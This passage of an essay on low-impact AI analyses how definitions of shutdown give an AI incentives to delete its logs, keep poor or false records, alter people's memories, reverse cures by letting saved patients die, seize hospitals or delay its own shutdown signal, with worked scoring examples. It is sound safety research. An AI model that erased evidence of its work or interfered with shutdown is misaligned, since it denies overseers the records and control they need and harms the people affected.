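Zhuang and colleagues can restore the files in a project folder, but they can't undo the effects of network requests or calls to outside services. According to *Always-On Agents*, payments and sent messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. Chen and colleagues say that undoing actions perfectly remains difficult when a service interacts with outside systems.

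Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. They rated 536 tools that agents can use, of which 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. The rest allow only compensation or need a difficult recovery. These draft ratings may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 67 of his 148 ratings were more severe than the draft and six were milder.

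The irreversible group includes tools that disclose information. An agent can delete a public message, but the people who read it may still remember it, and a backup can't change that.

For many of these effects, the best available cleanup is a further action. If an agent has sent a hundred customers the wrong price, people will want it to send a correction. Each customer will then have received two messages that they would not have received without the agent. If the deviation measure counts messages, the correction doubles the deviation.

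## Whether the system would erase evidence that it existed

When an agent sends a hundred customers the wrong price and then a correction, both messages stay in the customers' inboxes as evidence that the agent ran. Its activity log, its electricity bill, the invoices it paid, any news report about it and the memories of the people who worked with it are also evidence. A trace is any fact that is evidence someone switched the system on. These traces would not exist if the system had never run, so they are part of the residue, along with the leak and the cured patients.

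The choice of baseline slightly changes which traces count as residue. In the initial inaction baseline, the clinic AI sat idle for 30 days, so its log contains only a start-up entry. That entry also exists in the actual world, so only the records of what the AI did are residue. In Armstrong and Levinstein's not-X world, the AI never came on, so the start-up entry counts as well.

Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting in general as what happens when an agent "covers up its tracks". They seem to mean this figuratively, since their example is the agent that puts the vase back on the conveyor belt, which deceives nobody. But the phrase is literally true for records, because a log entry is one of the outcomes of running the system, and undoing it means deleting it.

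### Low impact as undetectability

Armstrong and Levinstein considered defining a low-impact AI as one that nobody could later detect. They imagine an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London. If someone with a partial description of this person and all of today's evidence can't tell whether the person ever lived, then the person very probably changed little. They caution that this test depends on the description used. Nobody can tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but that is because of the detail about his hair, and it doesn't mean the murders had little impact.

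To make the idea exact, they imagine an ideal observer with unlimited reasoning power. The observer knows what the world was like before the AI might have been turned on, and then examines data from perhaps 50 years later. The AI has had no impact if those data are equally probable given X (the AI was turned on) and given not-X.

An observer with all the data might always be able to tell, however careful the AI was. So Armstrong and Levinstein measure how soon the observer can tell. The observer receives a random share ρ of the data and works out the likelihood ratio,

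P(sample | X) / P(sample | not-X).

A ratio of 10 means that the sample is ten times as probable if the AI came on as if it did not. The measure is the smallest share at which the AI expects this ratio, or its inverse, to exceed 10. A tiny share is enough if the AI has reorganised the planet, because that leaves traces everywhere, but the observer needs a much larger share if the AI has changed little.

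A larger share therefore means less impact, so the penalty has to fall as the share rises. Armstrong and Levinstein call the share R, the same letter as the penalty in *u* − μ*R*, but subtracting the share directly would reward the AI for being easy to detect. One simple choice of penalty is 1 − ρ, which is 0 if the ratio never exceeds 10.

### Forty traces

Suppose the clinic AI has left *n* traces, each of which doubles the odds that it ran, and the sample includes each trace independently with probability ρ. A trace multiplies the ratio by 2 if it is in the sample and by 1 if it isn't, so on average it multiplies the ratio by 2ρ + (1 − ρ), which is 1 + ρ. The expected ratio for all the traces together is

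(1 + ρ)ⁿ.

This exceeds 10 once ρ is above 10^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Traces left | Share of the data needed | Penalty (1 − share) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.9% | 0.941 |
| 39 | 6.1% | 0.939 |
| 20 | 12.2% | 0.878 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.741 |
| 4 | 77.8% | 0.222 |
| 3 | never detected | 0 |

With three traces, even the complete data give a ratio of only 2³ = 8.

Suppose that 37 of the 40 traces are records, and the other three are the leak, a worn-out steriliser and an unusually low number of deaths. If the AI closes the valve and dries the floor, it removes one trace, and the share rises from 5.9% to 6.1%. If it deletes the 37 records instead, the observer can never detect the AI, so the penalty drops to zero while the water is still running. Deleting the records improves the score far more than the repair does, without reducing any other effect.

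The argument about the Londoner works because few people in nineteenth-century London tried to avoid leaving records. Records are normally a by-product of what someone does, so a person who left none probably did little that affected others. But an AI that scores better with fewer records can remove them directly, so their absence is no longer good evidence of low impact.

The averages in this example also hide how much the results vary by chance. With 40 traces and a 5.9% share, the observer finds two or three traces on average, and only about one sample in five contains at least the four needed for a ratio above 10. A few samples with many traces raise the average. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that their threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A designer could use the median ratio instead, but the AI would still gain by deleting records.

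They offered undetectability as only one of several possible measures for an AI at work. They worried mainly about an AI taking over the world, which deleting files would not hide from an ideal observer. They also suggested looking perhaps 50 years later, when most receipts would have been lost anyway and many witnesses would have died. A definition of shutdown applies from the shutdown signal onward, when all the traces are fresh, so it gives the AI a stronger reason to remove them.

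### What deletion leaves behind

A gap in a log is also evidence. Suppose each of the 37 deletions leaves a gap that multiplies the odds by 1.2. The observer then needs about 23% of the data. The AI is still better off than at 5.9%, but it is no longer undetectable. If a gap is as strong evidence as the missing record, the AI gains nothing by deleting the record. In a ledger that auditors check, a missing page may be stronger evidence than the page. The bank, the suppliers and the people who received the AI's emails also have their own copies, and any attempt to reach those copies creates new traces.

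The difficulty of erasing evidence doesn't always give the system a reason to keep honest records. A false entry crediting the AI's work to a nurse might be weaker evidence of the AI than the gap left by a deleted entry, because nurses would have done some of that work without the AI. A record that the AI never makes leaves no gap. So a system that planned for its own shutdown might have a reason to keep poor records from its first day.

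The AI can't simply delete what people remember. The manager who handed over the clinics remembers doing so, and the person who sends the shutdown signal knows the AI exists. Nobody would have sent that signal in the world without the AI, so the signal itself is evidence that the AI existed.

Suppose we add the manager's memory to the other 40 traces, and it multiplies the odds by 1,000. The observer then needs only 0.67% of the data, or 0.88% if the AI deletes all 37 records. So the AI gains almost nothing by deleting records as long as the manager remembers. To become undetectable, it would also have to change the manager's memory.

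Erasing the evidence would take serious interference with people. One imagined AI obscures people's vision so that they can't see their pink cars. The wiki entry *low impact* describes another that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing after receiving its task. These are thought experiments, and no existing system can edit a programmer. But in both, the AI does something grave to hide something that people would have been happy to notice.

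Whether the deviation measure counts this harm depends on what it compares. If it compares only the two worlds at time *t*, a perfect edit leaves no difference, and the harm to the manager isn't counted. A clumsy edit leaves an injured manager, worried colleagues and a police inquiry, which is probably a larger difference than the memory was. So for any system without large-scale control of the world, the definition probably gives little reason to interfere with people's minds. It can still give a strong reason to delete files, especially when nobody clearly remembers what they record.

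Even if an advanced AI conceals its existence in some good scenarios, Yudkowsky finds it hard to see why people would want its effects to be unnoticeable.

### Measures that leave records out

The AI's reason to erase evidence also depends on how detailed the deviation measure is. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with variables such as air pressure in Dhaka, and exclude any too directly connected with whether the AI came on. The AI's own electricity use can't be a variable, but a whole county's could be if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. They also suggest checking that the AI makes little difference to a wide range of utility functions, again excluding any that depend directly on whether it came on. A log file on a clinic's server changes none of these quantities, so the AI has no reason to delete it.

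However, people may act on what they read in the file. If a newspaper publishes the log and healthcare shares fall, the stock exchange's closing figures change too. Designers may also lose control over how coarse the description is. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its own features to better predict the consequences of its actions. The new features could include records that the designers left out.

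A measure can also be so detailed that erasing evidence is pointless. Armstrong and Levinstein rule out the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The AI certainly came on given X and certainly didn't given not-X, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does. Deleting a log can't change the fact that the AI once ran. The AI therefore has a reason to erase evidence when the measure is detailed enough to include records but covers only the present state of the world.

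Changing the baseline also removes the incentive to erase evidence. Naiff and Goel restate the undetectability proposal for single actions, comparing what an observer would expect after the AI acts with what they would expect if it did nothing. Yesterday's log entries exist in both cases, so deleting them would create a difference. The future inaction baseline has the same effect at shutdown. Records that exist when the shutdown signal arrives also exist in the baseline world, so erasing them would move the actual world away from the baseline.

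### Evidence and causal effect

Undetectability measures how much evidence the system leaves, but people who worry about side effects mostly care about what the system causes. These traces from the clinics show that the two can differ greatly.

| Trace | Evidence that the AI ran | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| A log that nobody reads | strong | almost none |
| A slow leak behind a wall | weak | large |
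| A newspaper report about the AI | strong | possibly large |
| A slightly warm building | weak | almost none |

Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison mixes evidence with effects. They say in a footnote that someone interested only in the causal consequences of X might prefer a counterfactual comparison, and that they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The distinction matters when something outside the AI affects whether it comes on. Suppose a thunderstorm can interrupt the switch-on signal. The AI coming on is then evidence that there was no storm, so fields without hail damage would count as a difference between X and not-X, although the AI had no influence on the hail. Armstrong and Levinstein's unstable gas largely avoids this problem, because whether it blocks the signal has little to do with anything else.

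A purely causal measure would give the AI less reason to erase records. Its log entries would still be effects, because the AI caused them, but each would count according to what it changes. A log that nobody reads changes only a small part of a disk, which any sensible tolerance would allow.

But some records have large effects. Suppose people learn from the log that the AI's scheduling error killed three patients. Their families sue, the town dismisses a manager, and the regulator rewrites the rules for clinics. None of this would have happened without the AI, and deleting the log would prevent most of it. A causal measure therefore still gives the AI a reason to delete the records people are most likely to need, though not the unimportant ones.

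Armstrong and Levinstein saw a similar difficulty in their own proposal. People might report and comment on the mere fact that an AI had done something, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and future AI development. They feared that an AI might then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. One of their precautions is to seal the AI in a box, mainly so that people outside can't see that it is active. This reduces the traces without deleting anything, but it suits a shutdown button poorly, because someone has to know what the AI is doing to decide when to stop it. Designers could instead exempt records from the comparison, much as Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the content of an AI's output.

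Even if the definition exempts records, an AI could gain by deleting them. The inspector has to estimate the world without the AI partly from records of what the AI did. If the clinics' files no longer show who received which treatment, the inspector can't tell that forty people would have died without the AI, and may put the deviation at zero. An AI trained on the inspector's verdicts would then benefit from deleting the files. Process-based definitions have the same weakness if the inspector relies on logs to find running copies. AI agents hid or denied some of their actions during 2026, which shows that they can conceal things, but not that they were trying to match a world in which they had never run.

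### Records after shutdown

People need the log to clean up. The cloud-repair agents could undo a failed repair because they had saved each earlier state. If the clinic AI deletes its log, the returning managers may not find out which valve it opened. The families can't learn why their relatives died, and the town has less evidence for deciding whether to use such a system again. In the world without the AI, nobody would need the log, so matching that world gives the AI no reason to keep it.

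The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are mainly those for certain sensitive uses and those built into regulated products.

- The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
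- The provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
- The provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Member states have to decide how it will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then.
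- For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, the logs must give the date and time at which each use started and ended.

A record of when a system started and stopped is about the most direct evidence that it ran, since the record would not exist if the system had never run.

The duty to keep a high-risk system's logs continues after the system is stopped. A provider that finds its system doesn't comply may have to disable or recall it, and the authorities can still ask for the logs. If a system deleted those logs as part of shutting down, it could satisfy an outcome-based definition of shutdown while putting its provider and deployer in breach of the law.

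The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a related rule for serious incidents, such as a death. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Because the rule concerns investigations by the provider, it may not cover a system that erases its own records automatically, although investigators would lose the same evidence.

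The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the logging duties without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

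If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties begin, those duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So if the clinic AI counted as high-risk and the town had started using it in 2026, the Act might not require anyone to keep its logs before 2030.

In one situation, the Act does require people to delete data when they stop using a system. Police who want to use remote biometric identification on earlier recordings to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority. They can request it up to 48 hours late. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. The deletion protects the person they were searching for. The police would have to delete the images, but the rule doesn't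 seem to require them to delete the start and end times of the search, so a record that they ran it could remain.

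## How much a system would do to restore the world

Closing a valve or deleting a log takes very little effort. Making the world match one in which the system never ran could take an enormous amount, and a more capable system can do more of that work. People already disagreed in 2012 about whether a system would want to do it.

### The nanotechnology objection

That year Armstrong posted an early version of his low-impact proposal, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, on the forum LessWrong. Like the later version, it gives an AI a bounded goal and penalizes it for differences between the actual world and one in which a random event kept the AI from running. In Armstrong's example, the AI earns utility for the first thousand paperclips and none for any more.

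Yudkowsky commented that an AI with such a penalty would end up using nanotechnology on a massive scale to try to cancel its own butterfly effects (small disturbances that grow into large ones) and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. Giving an AI a huge penalty to minimize seemed to him "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power".

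Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Armstrong thanks in the post, shared the pessimism about the proposal but rejected this objection. The AI can always do nothing and incur no penalty. If its utility lies between 0 and 1, any plan with an expected penalty above 1 scores below zero, so the AI will never choose it. The designers only need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for massive nanotechnology and, for some useful plans, smaller than the utility they gain.

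One commenter doubted that doing nothing is neutral, because the creators of an AI that switched itself off would build another. But in Armstrong's baseline a random event blanks the AI's output, so the creators see the same blank output as they would if the AI chose to do nothing, and they react the same way.

Yudkowsky then gave an example in which an AI answers "yes" to a mathematical question, and seeing the answer makes someone sneeze. The sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realizes this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can manage.

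Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes, and that a sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane. He suggested a simple model in which the hurricane happens if an odd number of small events occur. Any one event can tip the result, but an AI that is unsure about the others can't tell which way. If there are *n* other events and the AI has an independent chance *p* of being wrong about each, the sneeze changes its estimate of the probability by

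(1 − 2*p*)ⁿ.

With 100 other events and a 10% chance of error on each, the change is about 0.0000000002. With a 0.1% chance of error, it is about 0.82. Christiano's defence therefore depends on the AI being poor at forecasting chaotic systems. He thought anything close to perfect information about such a system was outlandish.

But an AI could predict some large effects without forecasting the weather. The commenter Wedrifid imagined a question whose answer proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because the refusal would show how significant the answer was. Yudkowsky said he would have picked a similar example, in which the answer predictably causes a researcher's relationship to break up and the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple.

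Another commenter asked why the AI wouldn't switch off, since using massive resources is itself a huge change. Someone in the thread replied that a penalty on net influence still permits offsetting.

### Testing the reply at shutdown

Christiano's argument works for an AI that has not yet acted, but a shutdown signal usually comes later. Suppose the AI's residue is *r*. If it does nothing, it scores at least −*r*. If it carries out a plan that leaves a total deviation of *p*, it scores at most 1 − *p*. It can therefore prefer the plan only if

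*p* < *r* + 1.

Before the AI has acted, *r* is 0 and the limit is 1, the same as Christiano's. Once the clinic AI has saved forty people, *r* is 40 under the initial inaction baseline, and the limit is 41. After the signal, the AI no longer gains anything from the task, so the limit is 40.

Suppose the AI could take control of every hospital in the region, and the takeover itself would cause a deviation of 25. The AI might consider this before it has acted, as a way to do its task, or after the signal, as a way to make sure that the forty patients die.

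| | Before it has acted | After it has saved 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Score for doing nothing | 0 | −40 |
| Score for the takeover | at most 1 − 25 = −24 | −25 |
| What it prefers | nothing | the takeover |

The argument that rules out the takeover at the start doesn't rule it out at shutdown. The AI will still reject anything that leaves the world further from the baseline than it is now, but that is a weak restriction if the AI has already changed the world a lot.

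An AI that had applied the penalty from the beginning would never have saved the forty people, because 1 − 40 is −39. The clinic AI, however, faces no penalty until the shutdown signal. An AI could also build up a residue by accident. In the Florida story, the AI learns the effects of its answer only after giving it. Christiano's version avoids this problem for a single answer by using the AI's beliefs when it chooses, but at shutdown the AI has to choose again, and by then it knows about the patients.

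The restriction is weaker still if the AI loses points every day. Over 30 days, an idle AI with a residue of 40 loses 1,200 points. If a larger takeover disrupts the region by 500 units a day for two days and then leaves a perfect match, the AI loses only 1,000 points, so it prefers the takeover. Over ten years, the idle AI would lose 146,000 points, so it would accept a single day of disruption thousands of times larger than the residue.

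Armstrong worried that an AI might seize the world with nanotechnology and rearrange it afterwards to reduce the penalty. In the comments, he proposed basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that rearranging the world later couldn't make up for the seizure.

At shutdown, the peak will be at least 40 whatever the AI does next, so the AI gains nothing by killing anyone. It also gains nothing by closing the valve until day 7, when the leak is about to exceed 40, and it can do up to 40 units of new damage without lowering its score. Another commenter objected that the world will look very different in a hundred million years simply because people used the AI for something, so the peak would be enormous even if everything went well.

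### Holding the world still

The entry *low impact* describes an extreme hypothetical case of the restoring motive, in which an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state expected if it had done nothing. Yudkowsky points out that even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert tiny forces on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If the deviation measure is fine enough and effort is not penalized, an AI that can predict these effects will always have some difference left to remove.

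The same entry describes an AI that sets up a weather-control system. The AI can't undo the disturbance it has already caused, but it can stop its later actions from disturbing the weather again. In one version, the AI is told to paint some cars and uses the job to quietly install the system, so that its next task will have less impact. It may also try to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

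An AI that expects a shutdown signal has a similar reason to prepare. The clinic AI could spend its 30 days gaining control over the town's hospitals and water supply. It would later have to undo those preparations too, but they might make the rest of the restoration much easier.

The motive can also vanish for reasons unrelated to what the AI did. Suppose the town has an identical second AI on standby. If the first AI had never acted, the second would have run the clinics, saved the same patients and opened the same valve. The first AI's residue is then close to zero, so it has no reason to harm its patients or to close the valve. In *low impact*, Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing that this problem also affects AIs while they are working. Each of two such AIs can count itself as harmless even though together they change a great deal.

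Yudkowsky's AI has a different motive. It takes over all matter to make sure it stays off. Suppose the chance that someone restarts the AI is 1% if it simply halts, 0.1% if it first destroys its backups, and 0.001% if it first seizes every computer on Earth. An AI whose only goal is to stay off will seize the computers because that lowers the chance of a restart by another 0.099 percentage points.

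This can happen under a process-based definition, so a better baseline doesn't prevent it. An outcome-based definition gives an AI more to guard, because the world has to stay within tolerance at every later time. The broomsticks in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keep filling a cauldron that is already full, may be doing something similar.

### What could limit the effort

The simplest way to limit restoration is to set a larger tolerance. With a tolerance of 40, the clinic AI is already within the limit for patients and has no reason to interfere with them. But the same tolerance would also allow the leak to grow for six days and forty more people to die. The town could set a high tolerance for survivors and a low one for water, but then someone would have to review the AI's effects and decide which ones matter.

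A tolerance also doesn't limit how much certainty the AI will seek. If it maximizes its chance of being within tolerance, it may keep working long after it has probably succeeded. The designers could tell it to stop once it is 95% sure, which would make it a "satisficer", an AI that settles for a good enough result. Armstrong calls building a satisficer the most obvious route to reduced impact but says it is unlikely to work. One difficulty is that the rule doesn't exclude a takeover that gives 99.999% certainty, since that also meets the 95% threshold.

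In Christiano's own example, the impact measure counts only what happens outside the AI's box during the next hour. After half an hour, people destroy everything in the box except the answer, and they read it once the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked whether the safety came from the short horizon, the short answer and the destroyed computer, and the impact measure added nothing. Christiano described the scheme as a way of formalizing "stay in the box". He was more doubtful than Armstrong that a low-impact AI could do useful work out in the world.

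A deadline makes large projects less attractive at shutdown. If only the first three days count, the clinic AI loses 120 points by staying idle, so a takeover that loses it 1,000 is no longer worthwhile, but killing the patients quickly still is. The deadline also removes any reason to prevent later damage, so an AI could ignore a leak that will be disastrous in a month. Christiano admitted that his AI could send out agents to lie in wait until the hour was up, although he thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect in the meantime.

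A good reason to cap the penalty is that very unlikely outcomes could otherwise dominate an AI's decisions. Yudkowsky recalls a proposed penalty, written on a whiteboard as a fraction, whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny chances of vast penalties. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-point penalty counts as 1,000 points, 25 times what the forty patients count for. With a cap of 10 points, that chance would count for almost nothing.

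But a cap can make a takeover more attractive. Suppose the takeover disrupts the region by 700 units a day for two days before producing a perfect match. Without a cap, the penalty for the takeover is 1,400 points, so the AI stays idle for 30 days instead and loses 1,200. With a cap of 10 points a day, the penalty is 300 for staying idle and only 20 for the takeover, because the cap reduces the penalty for the violent part of the plan far more than the penalty for the residue.

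Above the cap, a larger disturbance gets the same penalty as a smaller one, as with the agent that jammed the box in the corner. *Low impact* describes the extreme case, in which every available action already has the maximum penalty. If any action will rearrange the atmosphere, the agent gets no extra penalty for causing a hurricane where one would serve its goal.

The remaining option is to penalize the AI for the restoring itself. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested subtracting a penalty for the resources an AI uses, measured roughly by how much usable energy and order it consumes. A paperclip maker would then stop when the penalty for making another paperclip exceeded the paperclip's value. This would rule out spreading across galaxies to correct the positions of a few atoms. However, breaking things usually takes fewer resources than fixing them, so the penalty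 favours killing a patient over repairing a flooded clinic. The penalty also restrains systems less as they become more efficient. If restoring the town takes 100 units of energy, at a penalty of one point each, a system wouldn't do it to remove a residue of 40 points. A system ten times as efficient would need only 10 units and would go ahead.

Penalizing change instead of energy use avoids that weakness. Suppose the AI loses half a point for each unit of change that its actions after the signal make to the world, in addition to the penalty for any remaining deviation.

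| After the signal, the AI | Remaining deviation | Change it makes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| takes over the hospitals and reverses the cures | 25 | 65 | 57.5 |
| reverses the cures quietly | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The charge is enough to deter the takeover, but the AI still prefers to kill the patients quietly. The charge has to exceed one point per unit to deter that as well. At that rate, closing the valve also loses more points than it saves, so the AI leaves it open.

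## Definitions that try to keep cleanup and drop erasure

The town wants a definition of shutdown under which the clinic AI closes the valve, leaves the patients alive and keeps its records. Five repairs are meant to achieve some or all of this. Most were first designed to fix penalties on agents doing a task, so they need some adapting for an agent told to stop.

### Paying for a task that stays done

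Krakovna and colleagues proposed a reward for states where the task is complete, so the vase agent would earn 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact. They kept the initial inaction baseline so that the agent would still clean up after itself. They argue that designers can't be expected to list everything an agent should avoid, but should be able to specify the effects the task is meant to have.

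At shutdown, this works only if the AI keeps receiving points after the signal. Suppose the clinic AI loses 1 point a day for each of its forty patients who is still alive. The town then has to give it more than 40 points a day for as long as they live. At 45 points, the AI gains a net 5 points a day by leaving the patients alone. It still gains by closing the valve and deleting its log, because it loses points for the leak and the log and receives none for them.

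Lindner and colleagues' objections to this reward all apply to the clinics. If the reward were high enough, it would outweigh the penalty for locking the patients in the ward, where cars can't hit them. Running clinics also has no finished state, so the town would have to reward a proxy, such as the number of survivors, and any good effect the proxy didn't measure would stay unprotected.

Their remaining objection is that awarding points continually gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Designers could reduce this incentive by letting the agent count the points from days when it is off. But a running agent can guard a vase. If people break an unguarded vase one year in ten and a guarded vase one year in a hundred, the agent still expects more points from staying on.

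*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the attainable-utility penalty but automatically adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent works, with a guarantee on how often violations occur. This may help the agent balance its task against its side effects while it works. Once the task reward stops, though, no positive weight protects a lasting benefit.

### Restarting the baseline at each reward

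For designers who can't write such a reward, Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested moving the start of the baseline. Whenever the agent earns a task reward, the baseline restarts from the state at that moment and runs forward with the agent doing nothing. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt and collected its points, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so putting it back would be a deviation. Until the agent earns a reward, the baseline still runs from the beginning, so an agent that earns its only reward at the shop has a reason to close the door behind it.

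In the comments, Krakovna clarified that the new baseline world continues to change over time. A fixed copy of the rewarded state would penalize the agent for changes other people made afterwards, as the starting-state baseline does.

The scheme works only if rewards are rare. Designers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn, and an agent that earned a point for each step toward the shop would restart the baseline at each step. The scheme would then become the stepwise inaction baseline, including its problem with open doors. It also needs inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end of the task, so that the agent is penalized for delayed effects before they become part of the new baseline.

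Suppose the clinic AI earns its last reward on day 25, when its fortieth patient recovers, and the shutdown signal comes on day 30. All forty patients are alive in the baseline world, so they are safe. The valve depends on the date:

- If the AI opened the valve on day 20, the leak is already running when the baseline restarts. The rollout on day 25 charges the AI for the flood to come, so it has a reason to close the valve before then. If it hasn't done so by day 25, it has no reason to do so later.
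- If the AI opened the valve on day 27, the leak is a deviation at the signal, and the AI has to close it.

The restart also makes everything else that happened before the last reward part of the baseline, including any harm that the rollout failed to predict. If the AI had emptied strangers' pension accounts in the first week, the accounts would be empty in the baseline too, so the definition would give it no reason to return the money. Most of the log is also in the baseline, so the AI has a motive to delete only the entries for the last five days, which are probably the ones that anyone investigating the shutdown would most want to read.

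### Starting at the signal, with a list

The future inaction baseline already protects the patients and the whole log, but its main fault is that it leaves the leak running. Designers could fix this by listing the processes the AI must wind down and including those wind-downs in the baseline. The inspector would then compare the town with one in which every listed process ends in an approved way and the AI does nothing else. The AI would deviate from this baseline by leaving the valve open, not by closing it.

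Writing the list is the hard part, for the same reason that nobody can list every breakable thing in a room. A general entry such as "everything the system started that is still running" covers the leak, but also a patient's ventilator and a bus route that the AI set up for visitors. Each needs different treatment, since someone has to close the valve, hand over the ventilator and perhaps leave the bus route alone. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the shutdown behaviour people want may vary between them. Designers could write a separate list for each set of circumstances, but they would still have to foresee those circumstances.

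In the discussion of Vika's post, Alex Turner mentioned an idea that might replace the list. Designers could train a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen, and compare the agent with that policy instead of with an agent that does nothing. For the clinics, the simpler policy might act like a caretaker who closes any valve left open, and it would need no list of valves. The policy probably wouldn't cover machinery that no caretaker has ever seen.

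Other AI agents are especially awkward to list. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes an agent that builds a subagent and then does nothing. Under the simplest stepwise baseline, the builder's penalty drops to zero, and the subagent can pursue the goal without restraint. The future inaction baseline has the same flaw at shutdown, because a subagent that exists when the signal arrives carries on in both worlds. The trick fails under the initial inaction baseline if the deviation measure depends only on the state of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables does. Such a measure counts a change no matter which agent made it.

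One participant in the comments on that post suspected that the problem of recognising subagents in general was unsolvable. Another replied that designers only need to recognise the state before the subagent existed. That may be enough for a penalty on an agent at work. At shutdown, though, it means starting the comparison before the signal, so every patient the AI has saved since that starting point counts as a deviation again.

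Nayebi's model avoids the recognition problem by keeping a register of subagents. Creating a subagent is an explicit action that adds its description to the recorded state, and the subagent inherits its maker's rules, including the rule to shut down on request. Such a register could supply part of the list automatically, but it would miss people the system had hired by email. Nayebi also acknowledges that an attacker could overwrite the inherited rules, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of future steps is feasible.

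### When an agent opposes its own later standard

If the designers apply one standard while the AI works and another after the signal, the AI may try to defeat the second standard before the signal comes. Armstrong tests for time-inconsistency by asking whether an agent would give up something now to restrict its own later choices. An agent with stable goals normally has no reason to do that.

Suppose the clinic AI works under the initial inaction baseline on Thursday. The town plans to send the shutdown signal on Friday morning, when the standard changes to the future inaction baseline without a list. A repair requires the valve to stay open until Friday noon. Thursday's standard deducts 10 points if the valve is left open after that. Friday's standard deducts nothing for leaving it open and 2 points for closing it. On Thursday, the AI can therefore predict that it will leave the valve open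 on Friday, even though closing it would score better by Thursday's standard.

| What the AI does on Thursday | Cost by Thursday's standard |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Fits a timer that will close the valve | 1 |
| Talks the town into delaying the signal until the afternoon | 0.5 |

The timer is a good idea, but the AI prefers to delay the signal, so the change of standard gives it a motive to interfere with its own shutdown. The motive would be stronger if the standard changed in the other direction. An AI that earned points for living patients on Thursday, and would lose points for them on Friday, might give up some points to lock itself out of the wards. People might welcome that lock, but the AI would also have a reason to block the signal.

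Armstrong found that an agent can undermine its standard even if the designers never change it. Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid with a penalty for changes in its ability to reach a red button. In a two-step version, a robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel to a spot beside a medicine cupboard. The designers measure its impact by the change in its chance of opening the cupboard within a minute, and they subtract 2 points per unit of change. That chance is 50% at the start and 90% at the delivery spot, so the penalty is 0.8 points and the robot is left with 0.2. If the robot first gives up 0.1 points for a device that holds its chance at 50% wherever it stands, it avoids the penalty and finishes with 0.9.

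The robot never meant to open the cupboard, yet it accepts a loss to give up that option, only because the measure counts it. Armstrong showed that this can happen with the starting-state baseline and both kinds of inaction baseline, so choosing a different baseline doesn't solve the robot's case. He traced the problem to measures that depend on what the agent could do. Measures that only compare two states of the world largely avoid it, but choosing a different measure doesn't solve the valve case, because the objective itself changes there on Friday.

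*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* includes a related precaution. A contract fixes the null action before anyone sees the price of the real action, so an operator can't pick whichever comparison makes the agent look cheapest. The precaution doesn't obviously stop an agent from changing its own abilities, as the delivery robot does.

### Exempting the effects people want

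Armstrong and Levinstein knew that an AI with no impact would be useless, and they looked for ways to permit the impact people were hoping for. One is to leave the AI's output out of the comparison. Suppose the AI sends a message O. They add a device that sends a random message if the AI stays off, so that O has some tiny probability in either case. Armstrong and Levinstein then compare only worlds that contain the same message:

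R = max over *w* of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | not-X, O)|.

Suppose the clinic AI's only output is a treatment plan. In the rare case that the random device produced the same plan, doctors would follow it and the same forty patients would live. Because the patients survive in both cases being compared, their survival doesn't count as impact, but a leak the AI caused by some route other than the plan would still count.

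They are clear that this blocks the AI's other routes of influence and confines the danger to O, but does not make the message itself safe. It suits an AI that answers questions much better than one that runs equipment, because if the designers treated every valve and work schedule as output, they would have almost nothing left to compare.

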